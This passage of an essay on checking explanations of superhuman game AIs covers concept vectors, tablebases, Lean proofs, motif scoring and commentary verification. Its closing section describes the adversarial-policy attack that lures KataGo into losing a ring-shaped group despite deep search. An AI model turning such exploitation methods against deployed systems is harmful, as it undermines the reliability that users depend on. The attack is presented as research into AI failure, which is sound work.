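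Each position in a line produces a list of activations in a given layer of the network. Let z⁺ₜ be the list at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the list at the same step of a rejected line. The method looks for a concept vector v, a list of weights that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The product v·z is a weighted sum of the activations, used as a score for how strongly the concept is present. The constraint requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one throughout. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on relatively few activations. A vector of zeros would satisfy the problem as written, so a working version has to rule that out, for example by requiring a minimum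 gap between the scores. Schut and colleagues also added rejected lines that branched off later, to reduce the number of vectors that would fit by chance.

They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. They then kept the vectors that helped another network learn, and filtered these for novelty.

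For this filter, the researchers passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, although the human positions were slightly more varied. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions from one set of games or the other. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

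A vector that passes the filter is new relative to a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Chess players may still know the concept but rarely get to use it. Passing the filter also isn't evidence that AlphaZero used the concept to choose its moves.

To check that concept vectors can influence moves, Schut and colleagues amplified them. They replaced the activations z with

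(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v,

where α and β control how far the activations move towards the concept. They did this on a standard set of puzzles with 100 positions for each strategic theme, such as vacating a square for another piece. Amplifying a theme's vector could make the network choose the theme's solutions more often. The improvement was largest for the vectors that best separated positions with the theme from positions without it, which serves as a rough control.

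These were human themes with known solutions, so the experiment validates the method but not the newly discovered concepts. To test the concept behind Qc1, we could subtract its vector in that position, check whether the network becomes more likely to play Rxh5, and repeat this with random vectors of the same length. Even a clear result would connect Qc1 only to the vector, not to the description "dynamic piece manoeuvres that span the board", which people added afterwards.

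The method also assumes that a weighted sum can represent a concept. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption and accept that they may miss concepts that the network represents in other ways. Opposite-coloured bishops, a familiar idea in endgames, could be one such concept. Suppose one unit in the network is 1 when White's bishop is on dark squares and 0 otherwise, and a second unit does the same for Black's. The bishops are on opposite colours when exactly one unit is 1. If the weights are a and b, these positions must score at least as high as those in which both units are 1 or both are 0. This requires a ≥ a + b, b ≥ a + b, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, which is possible only if both weights are zero. The method would find nothing in that layer, even though the two units contain all the information. It could succeed in a later layer if the network had combined the two facts into one direction.

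Failing to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used similar vectors to probe a chess transformer that plays without search. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65% in deep ones, and concluded that the deep layers drift away from human concepts. The deep layers might instead store the same concepts in a form that the probes missed. A small nonlinear probe did even worse, but it may have had too few examples to learn from. The study only used probes, so it doesn't show which concepts affected the model's moves at either depth.

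### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a model's reasons are the real ones. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested a version of this claim on classifiers for data in tables, such as credit or medical records. The study made 93,510 comparisons between models across 24 datasets, and considered cases in which two models gave identical predictions. It used SHAP, a standard method that divides the credit for a prediction among the input features, to compare how the two models ranked the features. In 35.4% of cases, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order.

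Most of the disagreement was between different types of model. In a linear model, the credit for a feature depends only on its weight and how far its value is from the average. A model built from decision trees can learn that education matters more for people with experience, so the credit for education may depend on experience too. In one of Thackshanaramana's examples, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but one gives most weight to prior convictions and the other to age. Each explanation may be faithful to its model.

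These models agreed on yes-or-no predictions, so their underlying probabilities could still differ, and SHAP scores don't come from intervening on the models' internals. The study also didn't include game-playing policies. Still, two chess programs that both play Qc1 could do so for different reasons, so an explanation faithful to one may be false of the other. We can't tell from the strength of the move which explanation is faithful.

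### A language model that reads Leela's activations

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, which seems to offer a more direct approach. QUEEN connects a small language model to a newer Leela network, so the language model can use Leela's internal activations as it writes. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connection on factual questions, such as which pieces could give check after a given sequence of moves. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol explain 15,000 positions, discarded explanations that contained illegal moves or mistakes, and trained QUEEN on the rest.

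Seven rounds of further training followed. In each round, the current version of QUEEN explained a position and the positions after three promising moves. Another language model combined the explanations of the three later positions into an account of why one move was best, and the researchers trained QUEEN to write such accounts directly. They used Stockfish to filter out accounts that led to worse moves. QUEEN's estimated Lichess rating rose from 1782 to 2697, just below the median grandmaster's 2730.

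Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated the explanations in three ways:

| Property | What they measured | Result for QUEEN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Playing strength in 32 games | Rating of 2697 |
| Substantiation | Share of predicted lines without a mistake | 68.8% on tactical puzzles, 66.6% on general positions |
| Coherence | Scores out of 5 from a language model | 3.51 for the choice of lines, 2.76 for the use of chess concepts, 4.45 for fluency |

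The first two tests concern the moves. QUEEN could recommend an excellent move and a correct line while giving a reason that influenced neither. The third test examines the prose, including whether it describes the purposes and consequences of moves correctly, but a judge who sees only the text can't know what produced it. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also written QUEEN's first training examples and gave its own explanations the highest score for concepts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *DECODE* that errors can go unnoticed when language models both write and grade explanations of a network's internal features, because there is no correct answer to compare the explanations with.

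Two further experiments bear more directly on faithfulness. Early in training, a version of QUEEN without Leela lost all its games, and only 9.7% of its first moves in tactical puzzles were sound, compared with 73.9% for the version with Leela. QUEEN's strength therefore depends on Leela's activations, but this doesn't show that its sentences describe them. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's move and invents a reason afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This is evidence against simple copying, but where their moves differed, QUEEN's explanation can't be the reason for Leela's choice.

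The explanation might still be faithful to QUEEN's own choice. QUEEN writes its analysis before it states its move, so the analysis may help to determine the move. We could test this by changing one claim in the analysis, letting QUEEN continue from there, and comparing the effect with that of changing an irrelevant claim. To test whether the prose describes Leela, we could disrupt the information about h4 in a puzzle like Jenner and colleagues' and see whether QUEEN stops mentioning the checkmate there, but still mentions it when we disrupt the information about another square. The tests of accuracy, substantiation and coherence include neither kind of experiment, so they don't measure QUEEN's faithfulness.

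### A real reason can be a bad one

An intervention can show that a model used a reason, but it can't show that the reason is good. If Sandmann and colleagues are right about the forgotten puzzles, "Leela avoided the sacrifice because it was risky" is a faithful explanation of a mistake. The researchers knew that caution was wrong in these puzzles because Lichess supplied the winning moves, and Leela's own search agreed with them in 99.4% of cases. In a position with no known solution, the same intervention could make Leela play the same kind of sacrifice, but we still wouldn't know whether it was a good move.

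## Exact oracles: solved endgames and checked proofs

For some chess positions, we know whether a sacrifice is good because a computer has worked out the result under perfect play. An endgame database, or tablebase, lists this result for every arrangement of a few given pieces, counting kings and pawns as pieces. Tablebases are exact oracles, or sources of proved answers, and so are proof checkers, which verify mathematical proofs step by step.

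### Building a database backwards

The obvious way to solve a position, searching forwards through every move and reply, can examine the same positions many times. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, calculated the size of such a search for one of the simplest endings, king and pawn against king. A position offers about seven moves, and the longest win takes 38 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). A naive search from a single position could therefore visit 7³⁸ positions, or about 10³², but the ending has only about 200,000 different positions, so nearly all of the search would be repetition.

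A database program avoids the repetition by storing one entry for each position and working backwards from the end of the game. To find every position that White can win, it does the following:

1. It lists all legal positions, with White to move and with Black to move, and leaves every entry blank.
2. It marks the positions in which Black is in checkmate as won in 0 moves.
3. It marks a position with White to move as won if at least one move leads to a marked position.
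4. It marks a position with Black to move as won for White if Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a marked position.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a complete pass adds no new marks.

The program also records how long each win takes. If d is the number of White moves until checkmate, then

d = 1 + the smallest d that White can reach, with White to move;

d = the largest d that Black can reach, with Black to move.

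Here is a tiny example with a white king and rook against a black king.

| White | Black | To move | Reason for the mark | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King b6, rook h8 | King b8 | Black | Black is in checkmate | 0 |
| King b6, rook h1 | King b8 | White | The rook can go to h8, with checkmate | 1 |
| King b6, rook h1 | King a8 | Black | The only legal move is to b8 | 1 |
| King c6, rook h1 | King a8 | White | The king can go to b6 | 2 |

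If it is Black's turn instead in the position in the second row, Black's king can go to a8, which allows checkmate at once, or to c8, which doesn't. The program can't mark this position until it has marked the one after the move to c8.

The blank entries are as certain as the marked ones. If a position with White to move is still blank at the end, every White move leads to another blank position. If Black is to move, either the game is over by stalemate or at least one move leads to another blank position. Black can therefore keep the game in blank positions, and White never gives checkmate. The program can't work out a single entry in isolation, because it can't establish that a position is not a win until the whole process has finished.

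Captures and promotions lead to endings with different pieces, so the program needs the results of those endings first. Shapiro also points out that pawns never move backwards, so the program can divide the work by the pawn's rank. It has to solve the positions with a pawn on the third rank before those with the pawn on the second.

The method is exact, but a program that implements it can have bugs. Müller and Haworth (2013) mention in *Rook versus Bishop* that the first six-piece database, from 1987, had a few errors in rare positions. They checked their own analyses against databases from several different programs. Shapiro found a neater check while preparing a database for pawn endings. He compared promotion to a queen with promotion to a rook in about 670,000 legal positions, and found exactly one where only the rook won. That position comes from a famous chess study of 1895, in which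 a new queen would allow stalemate.

### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published their analysis of king and two bishops against king and knight. They judged the defender safe with the knight one diagonal step from a corner, for example on b7, and the king close beside it. Chess manuals repeated this judgment for more than 130 years. John Roycroft, an English endgame specialist, questioned it in 1972 but could not prove it wrong.

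In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built the database for the ending of two bishops against a knight. It proved that the bishops win in general, even against the Kling and Horwitz set-up. In the longest wins, capturing the knight takes 66 moves.

The old verdict was wrong that the set-up holds for ever and that a defender who reaches it has a theoretical draw, but it was right that the set-up is hard to break. A defender still has good reason to aim for it, since the attacker may not find a plan that takes dozens of accurate moves. If a program in 1980 had recommended playing for this ending "because two bishops beat a knight", a grandmaster could have cited every manual to reject the explanation, even though it was sound.

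It would also have contained very little detail, because the database records the result of every position and the length of the win but not how the bishops break the set-up.

### Fifty moves

The database solves the problem its builder specified, which may differ from the one the players face. Under the rules of chess, a player can claim a draw if each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Müller and Haworth note that Thompson's result does not account for this rule.

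With two bishops against a knight there are no pawns, so only a capture can restart the 50-move count. If White can force the capture of the knight within 50 moves, the position is still a win. If the quickest forced capture takes 51 to 66 moves, Black can claim a draw first. "The bishops win" is therefore true of these positions only without the 50-move rule. Near the limit, a few inaccurate moves can turn a win into a draw.

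This happened in 1978, when the grandmasters József Pintér and David Bronstein reached the ending. The bishops had a theoretical win, but the game was drawn under the 50-move rule. At the time, the result would have seemed to support Kling and Horwitz. But we would expect a long defence and a draw whether the set-up was unbreakable or the win was just too long or too difficult, so it was hard to tell which was true from practical play.

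After 1983, players could prepare for this ending. *A Database as a Second* describes how Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game at the 1992 Linares tournament in a position that could lead to it. Timman studied published computer analysis of the ending before play resumed, and won.

Endgame databases count different things because people ask different questions. Some count the moves to checkmate, some to checkmate or a change in the pieces on the board, and some to the next capture or pawn move, the number the 50-move rule depends on. Müller and Haworth give all three for one long ending of rook and pawn against bishop and pawn: 73, 50 and 41. A reader who saw only the 73 might think the rule saves the defender, but the next capture or pawn move comes within 41 moves and restarts the count.

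The best move can also depend on which number is used. The move that leads to the quickest checkmate may delay the next capture, and vice versa. Anyone who explains a move as "the best winning move" therefore needs to specify which number they mean.

### How often the experts were wrong

The bishops are a famous case partly because such reversals are unusual. Müller and Haworth consider endgame theory fairly stable and say the verdict on a major position very seldom changes. They also find that the databases show how well top players handle endgames. Experts therefore probably reject few sound verdicts on simple endings. The reversals Müller and Haworth describe involve very long wins or surprising defences, where experience would be least reliable.

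Some of these errors were the opposite of the one about the bishops. Human theorists assumed that a queen and two pawns on the g- and h-files beat a lone queen. The databases showed that this endgame is usually a draw if the defending king is well placed.

Other claims were too sweeping. The trainer Mark Dvoretsky reportedly thought that White should always win with a rook and a pawn on a2 against a bishop and a pawn on a3. White wins 81% of the positions with White to move and 39% of those with Black to move. Even these figures probably make the claim look more accurate than it is, because they include many positions in which White can simply take a piece. Rook against bishop without pawns, for example, is normally a draw, but White, with the rook, wins 35% of the positions with White to move and only 3% of those with Black to move, so the percentage of won positions in a database differs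 from the percentage of games a player should expect to win.

Müller, a grandmaster and endgame author, also reports one of his own mistakes. In a position from the game Tiviakov–Korsunsky (1989), White had a rook and two pawns against a bishop and two pawns. Müller had written many times that Black's position was a fortress that White could not break into. In a 2012 book, Jonathan Hawkins pointed out that White can win by exchanging a pair of pawns. The starting position had eight pieces, too many for the databases of the time. The exchange leaves six, and a database proves that White wins from there, although at one point the white king has to move to f5, away from the pawns. Chess engines without databases did not find this win in 2013.

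### Checking a rule on every position

A database can also test whether an explanation generalizes, if someone states it precisely enough. Shapiro did this with an ending in which White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from promotion, against a king and rook. The task was to decide whether White, to move, could win. Players of international master strength, one level below grandmaster, would consider this difficult.

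Danny Kopec, a former Scottish chess champion, supplied example positions and their results. A learning program turned these into a rule, and Kopec could add examples to correct the rule's mistakes. The problem was divided into smaller questions that a player would recognise, such as whether Black can attack the white king and the pawn behind it along one line.

Shapiro then compared the rule with a database of the ending, which had played no part in producing it. The final rule was correct in every position. This is stronger evidence than any sample can provide, because the database includes every position that looks like a win but isn't.

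In solved endgames, an exact oracle can therefore settle most of what an explanation claims. We can check "this move is better" by looking up both moves, and "this is the only winning move" by looking up each alternative. "The attack fails" is no harder to check, because the database entry already accounts for every attacking try. A general reason takes more work, because someone first has to turn it into a rule that can be checked. The database can't be used to check the mechanism claim.

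### Testing neural programs on solved endings

The same databases can measure how often a superhuman policy goes wrong. In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with perfect play in three- and four-piece endings. They tested an intermediate and a strong version of Leela, each with and without search. Without search, the policy network alone chose the moves. Haque extended the comparison to five pieces in a thesis of the same name.

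More training and deeper search both greatly increased the number of optimal moves. The programs still made mistakes, even in these very small endings.

Researchers have since run similar tests on Stockfish. They have also tested KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, on endgames made up of separate regions, which another program can solve exactly.

What counts as a mistake again depends on the question. A move that wins in 30 moves instead of 10 does not change the result, so a test based on results does not count it as a mistake. A database would also give AlphaZero's push to g4, which draws, the same result as the moves the grandmaster preferred.

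An error rate from four-piece endings is also weak evidence about positions with many pieces. Researchers had solved every ending with up to seven pieces by 2013, and the databases cover only some endings with eight. AlphaZero's Qc1 position has far more pieces, and its main line stops long before few enough remain for a database to cover the position, so no exact oracle can confirm that the kingside attack fails.

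### The matrix multiplication exponent

Mathematics has exact oracles that do not depend on the number of pieces. In November 2026, one of them settled a question that many experts had expected to turn out differently.

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach. Doubling n multiplies the work by 8 with the usual method, by 7 with Strassen's, and by 4 if the exponent is 2. ω can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries.

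By 2024 researchers had reduced the best known exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2, though they had little evidence for this. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be". In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in 2, though he saw no strong argument for or against it.

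OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8. In October it published a method that reaches 9/4, and several mathematicians then proved the same bound in their own ways. In November it proved the matching lower bound, which shows that no method can do better.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines how the lower bound works:

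1. Suppose that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. That algorithm could then compress a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating the compression would make the network cheaper each time.
3. But a separate theorem sets a minimum cost for such networks.
4. Enough compression would push the cost below this minimum, which is impossible, so no such algorithm exists.

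### Which part Lean checked

OpenAI also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language for definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. As with an endgame database, nobody has to trust the judgement of whoever found the answer.

The checked theorem is that the exponent is 9/4 over every field. A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the fractions. In the Lean version, an algorithm is a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one unit.

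The written paper also allows algorithms to divide, and it gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, for every n of at least 2. The Lean proof covers neither division nor this bound, so only the written proof supports the bound. Leaving out division matters little for the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms over infinite fields can avoid division without changing the exponent.

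*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), from Go Check Yourself, a website that examines such proofs, describes a rebuild of the whole 257,771-line Lean proof. Two separate checking programs accepted it and found no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Using two checkers guards against a bug in one of them, much as a second database guards against a bug in the first.

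No proof checker can verify that a formal statement means what people think it means, so somebody has to read the definitions and compare them with the original question. Maier did so for the exponent and found the statement short and readable. The task is bigger for OpenAI's October release of 372 results, 42% of which came with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A correct proof of a slightly different statement could mislead in the same way as using Thompson's database to predict a tournament game without accounting for the 50-move rule.

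### Why a checked theorem does not certify its explanation

Any mathematician who still believes that the exponent is 2 is wrong, regardless of reputation. Mathematicians can accept 9/4 and still reasonably reject an explanation of why it is 9/4, because Lean has not checked that explanation.

Maier, for example, suggests that decades of work stalled near 2.37 because the true value was never 2. The theorem explains why nobody reached 2, but not why progress stopped at 2.37, since there was still room to improve down to 2.25. The reason for that must lie in the methods people were using. Maier's explanation is therefore at best partial, even though the theorem it rests on is certain.

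Maier also describes a geometric picture behind the proof. The paper gives mathematical objects called tensors a "price" that behaves like a distance, and the critical case is a tripod with three equal arms, which produces the ratio 9/4. This may be the best short explanation of why the exponent has this value, but the Lean file doesn't state that the tripod is the reason. Another proof might reach 9/4 without a tripod, and both would pass the check.

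The written proof and the checked proof can differ. According to Go Check Yourself, the paper relies on companion preprints for one of its steps, while the Lean version proves that step itself. The two may use the same idea, but the kernel checks only the Lean version. The proof can also be correct without being informative. At one point it shows by contradiction that a certain positive number exists, without finding its value.

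People therefore still have to work out what the proof means. Shpilka (2026) presented the October method for human readers within weeks, in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Aaronson thinks it may take years to understand the new solutions. The proof also doesn't show how OpenAI's model found it, which is a question about mechanism.

Parts of an informal explanation can become theorems. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, who extended the October method to every field, also proved that arguments of its kind can never give an exponent below 9/4. Maier stresses that this limits one method, not all algorithms. The explanation of the long stall near 2.37 lacks a similar proof that the older methods could not have gone much further.

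## Using deeper search to test an explanation

No endgame database covers AlphaZero's Qc1 position, so the best available check is a search-based oracle, a program that explores many continuations and estimates the value of the resulting positions. It can examine any position, but its estimates can be wrong.

### Why search can correct a policy

A policy network proposes a move from the current position alone, without checking what will follow. Search checks by playing out some of the continuations, and even a very short search helps. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) compares two ways of using AlphaZero's network. One plays the move to which the network gives the highest probability. The other evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best, which amounts to a search one move deep. With this search, the network solved 82.1% of a set of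 chess puzzles, compared with 61.0% without it, and its rating was 233 points higher.

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero is about 1,000 rating points weaker when it plays directly from its policy network than when it uses a full search. A player that much weaker would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

When a deep search contradicts the network's first choice, the search is usually right. It can still be wrong in the disputed position, because it has to stop each line somewhere and estimate the value of the last position.

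### Four checks

The explanation of Qc1 was that White's kingside attack achieves nothing, while the pieces can be useful on the queenside. An engine can check this in four ways:

1. Search Qc1 and Rxh5 to increasing depths. If Qc1 is better, its lead should settle down instead of shrinking or changing sign.
2. Play out the promised consequence. After Qc1, White's pieces should reach useful squares on the queenside, and White's score should hold or rise.
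3. Give the opponent the best replies. A plan that works only after a weak reply is not a reason to play the move.
4. Edit the position so that the stated reason no longer applies, then compare the moves again. If removing one of Black's defenders makes the attack work, Rxh5 should overtake Qc1.

Although an edit like this reveals little about faithfulness, a change of move is the result to look for when testing soundness.

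*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), a study of positions that engines rate as level, used a strict version of the depth check. Stockfish 18 searched each position to depths of 12, 16, 20, 25 and 28. A position counted as level only if the final score was within 10 centipawns of zero and the last three scores were within 50 centipawns of each other. The depths included both odd and even numbers because an engine's score can alternate between the two. Of 7,465 positions that had looked roughly level at depth 12, only 1,661 passed, partly because the limit on the final score was tighter than the one used at depth 12. Leela, an engine with a different design, then scored the positions again.

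Researchers can also test an engine's consistency without knowing any correct answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) did this for Leela and Stockfish. An engine should, for example, give equivalent scores to a position and its mirror image with the colours swapped, and its score should not change when a player makes the only legal move. If two such scores differ widely, at least one of them is wrong, but scores that agree can both be wrong.

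Monroe and Chalmers give an example of editing a position. In a game against Stockfish, Leela as Black pushed a pawn to b4, which trapped White's rook on b3. A related network they trained gave this move a probability of 37%. They then removed White's pawn on b2, so that the push no longer trapped the rook, and the probability fell to 4.76%. The network's estimate of Black's winning chances also fell, from 40.3% to 17.1%, even though White now had one pawn fewer.

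This is good evidence that the trap made b4 attractive to the network. But removing a pawn also changes the material and the pawn structure, so a careful test would remove a different pawn as a control. To find out whether the trap really makes b4 a good move, we would also need to search both versions of the position with a separate engine.

### Scoring a reason on unseen positions

Press and Golubev built a repeatable test out of similar checks. In their test, an explanation consists of "motifs", yes-or-no properties of a position written as short computer programs. A good motif holds where the best move has kept its advantage and fails where the advantage is gone. For each of 100 starting positions from master games, the test works as follows:

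1. Stockfish 18 finds a best move worth 75 to 125 centipawns and an alternative worth at least 75 centipawns less.
2. It explores several good continuations after the best move and keeps 12 positions in which the advantage survives. These are the positives.
3. It does the same after the weaker move and keeps 12 negatives.
4. It goes back to the good continuations, replaces a late move by the stronger side with one that loses the advantage, and keeps eight nearby negatives. Each differs from a good continuation only in the last move by each side.
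5. A language model sees four positives and four negatives and proposes up to three motifs.
6. The other eight positives, eight negatives and all eight nearby negatives test each motif. Its score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three groups.

Stockfish keeps only quiet positions, those with no check and no obvious way to win material, because the material count can be misleading in the middle of an exchange.

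The motif from the first section, "Black has a pawn on d6", shows why the nearby negatives matter. In that position, the best move was cxd4 and the alternative was Qxb5.

| Group | How the position arose | Pawn on d6? | Is the motif's answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | cxd4, then good play | Yes | Yes |
| Negative | Qxb5, then good play | No | Yes |
| Nearby negative | cxd4, then good play until one late weak move | Yes | No |

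The pawn shows which move White chose, but not why the choice was good.

Scoring a motif by its lowest accuracy, rather than its average, exposes this failure. A motif that is wrong about every nearby negative but right about every positive and every other negative has an average accuracy of 67% and a score of 0. Several motifs from leading models failed this way, including one from Anthropic's Opus 5 that required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook.

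A program that answered true or false at random would score about 35% on average, because the score is the lowest of three accuracies, which tends to be well below 50%. An average near 30% over many motifs therefore means that many of them are wrong about most of the positions in at least one group. A high score for a single motif is much more informative. Press and Golubev also report a motif from Opus 5 that holds only if White has a pawn on at least the fifth rank and all of Black's bishops and knights are still on Black's side of the board. It scored 87.5%, which random answers would very rarely achieve.

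When Press and Golubev simply asked language models for motifs, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2%. The best of the eight models scored 17.3%. The models failed to name a property that goes with the advantage. Miscalculation was not the cause, because Stockfish had already supplied the continuations.

### How BinProp finds better motifs

BinProp, Press and Golubev's method, builds a collection of motifs before analyzing any particular move. It uses 100,000 positions where the player to move is clearly better and 100,000 where that player is clearly worse. A language model proposes a motif, and BinProp measures how much more often it holds in the better positions than in the worse ones. For example, "The player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones, a gap of 56 percentage points.

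BinProp keeps a motif if the gap exceeds one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate another. After 100 proposals, it has 11 to 44 motifs, depending on the model. To explain a move, it looks for motifs that hold in the four positives and fail in the four negatives, and favors those with a large gap.

This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 20.5%. The eight models gained an average of 15.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 13.5 to 17.9.

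Most of the benefit seems to come from having a collection of general motifs and checking which ones fit the example positions. When Press and Golubev chose motifs by their gaps alone, Qwen3.5's score fell from 17.8% to 1.6%. Giving the model feedback on its earlier proposals had mixed effects. BinProp also improved the scores of all eight models in Go, but in draughts it lowered Fable 5's score from 35.5% to 24.1%.

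A motif describes a position, so it can't easily express a plan. The explanation of Qc1 involves a sequence of moves that brings the pieces to the other side of the board. A motif could show whether the pieces have arrived, but not whether White was right to start moving them.

Press and Golubev also checked whether better motifs help to choose better moves. They built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs and compared the evaluators' moves with Stockfish's. Evaluators whose motifs had higher average scores matched Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. This is weaker support than it seems, because Stockfish also labeled the positions as positive or negative. If Stockfish misjudged some type of position, a motif could score highly by reproducing the mistake, which would also help an evaluator match Stockfish's moves.

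### What the titled players' choices show

In Press and Golubev's study, 15 titled players also compared pairs of explanations, one from direct prompting and one from BinProp, without seeing the scores. Across 232 choices, they picked the higher-scoring explanation 60.8% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 49.8% to 71.5%, so it just includes the 50% we would expect if the scores were unrelated to the players' preferences.

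The 63% agreement between pairs of players limits how often any score could match their choices. If every question divided the players in the same proportions, about 75% of them would choose the more popular explanation, since 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63. A score that always picked that explanation would therefore match about 75% of individual choices. The actual score got roughly two-fifths of the way from guessing to that limit. On questions where the players were unanimous, they preferred the higher-scoring explanation 77.5% of the time, but this figure comes from only 71 answers, and the lower end of its interval is 53%.

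The scores are therefore probably related to what strong players find explanatory. The study doesn't show that the higher-scoring explanations are sound, because the players judged which of two explanations was better, and both could have been poor.

### Checking written commentary

Ordinary chess commentary makes many claims at once, so it can't be tested as a single yes-or-no property. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) split commentaries by six language models into small claims. A seventh system, a copy of GPT-5.4 with more than 15 chess tools, checked each claim. Some tools look up simple facts, such as which squares a piece attacks, and others search with Stockfish. According to one commentary, a queen move to e4 centralised the queen, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared an invasion along the e-file. The tools confirmed only the first claim, because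 the queen didn't attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocked the file.

Across 325 moves, 22.0% of the checkable claims GPT-5.4 wrote without tools were wrong, compared with 9.2% when it could use tools while writing.

To decide whether a move was bad, Hebbar and colleagues converted Stockfish's score into a percentage chance of winning, using the Lichess version of the logistic curve described earlier, with k = 0.00368. The loss from a move is the chance of winning after the engine's best move minus the chance after the move played. A move that loses up to 10 percentage points counts as good, 10 to 20 as an inaccuracy, 20 to 30 as a mistake and more than 30 as a blunder.

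The conversion matters because the same loss in centipawns can change the chance of winning by very different amounts. Going from +800 to +700 reduces it by only about 2 percentage points, while going from 0 to −100 reduces it by about 9. Both moves still count as good. So does a move that reduces an advantage of +100 to 0, although under Press and Golubev's test that advantage would count as lost. Two studies using the same engine can therefore reach different conclusions about whether there is anything to explain.

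The tools greatly improved verdicts on moves. Of 41 mistakes and blunders, GPT-5.4 identified 5 without tools and all 41 with them. Hebbar and colleagues point out that this mainly shows the model can read an engine's score. The tools did not help GPT-5.4 find more of the ideas that expert commentators considered important. It mentioned 44.6% of them without tools and 44.0% with them, although some other models improved considerably.

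Two commentaries on the same chess move show the difference. Black gives check with the queen on h4, which forces White's king to g1. Black's rook then captures a bishop on g2 with check, opening a diagonal that lets Black's queen take White's. One commentary explains this, while the other says the queen check is good because it builds a mating attack, and gives a line in which White replies badly. The second commentary is right that the move is good, and the tools did not reject its individual claims, but it does not explain why the move wins.

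The checking system missed 21% of the errors in 29 claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as wrong, compared with 48% without tools. Sometimes the language model misread correct information from the tools. The system also leaves out purely strategic claims, such as "the pieces are more useful on the queenside", because no tool can verify them directly.

### A mistake that survives ten million visits

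All of these checks rely on the engine's evaluations. Researchers have found a blind spot in a superhuman Go program, a class of positions where its evaluations are badly wrong and remain wrong after a very deep search.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network during search to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

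In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late.

The table shows how often the adversary won as KataGo searched more. A visit is one cycle of the search.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
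|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search helped, but the last two rates come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

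KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. This high, stable estimate would have given a user no warning that something was wrong.

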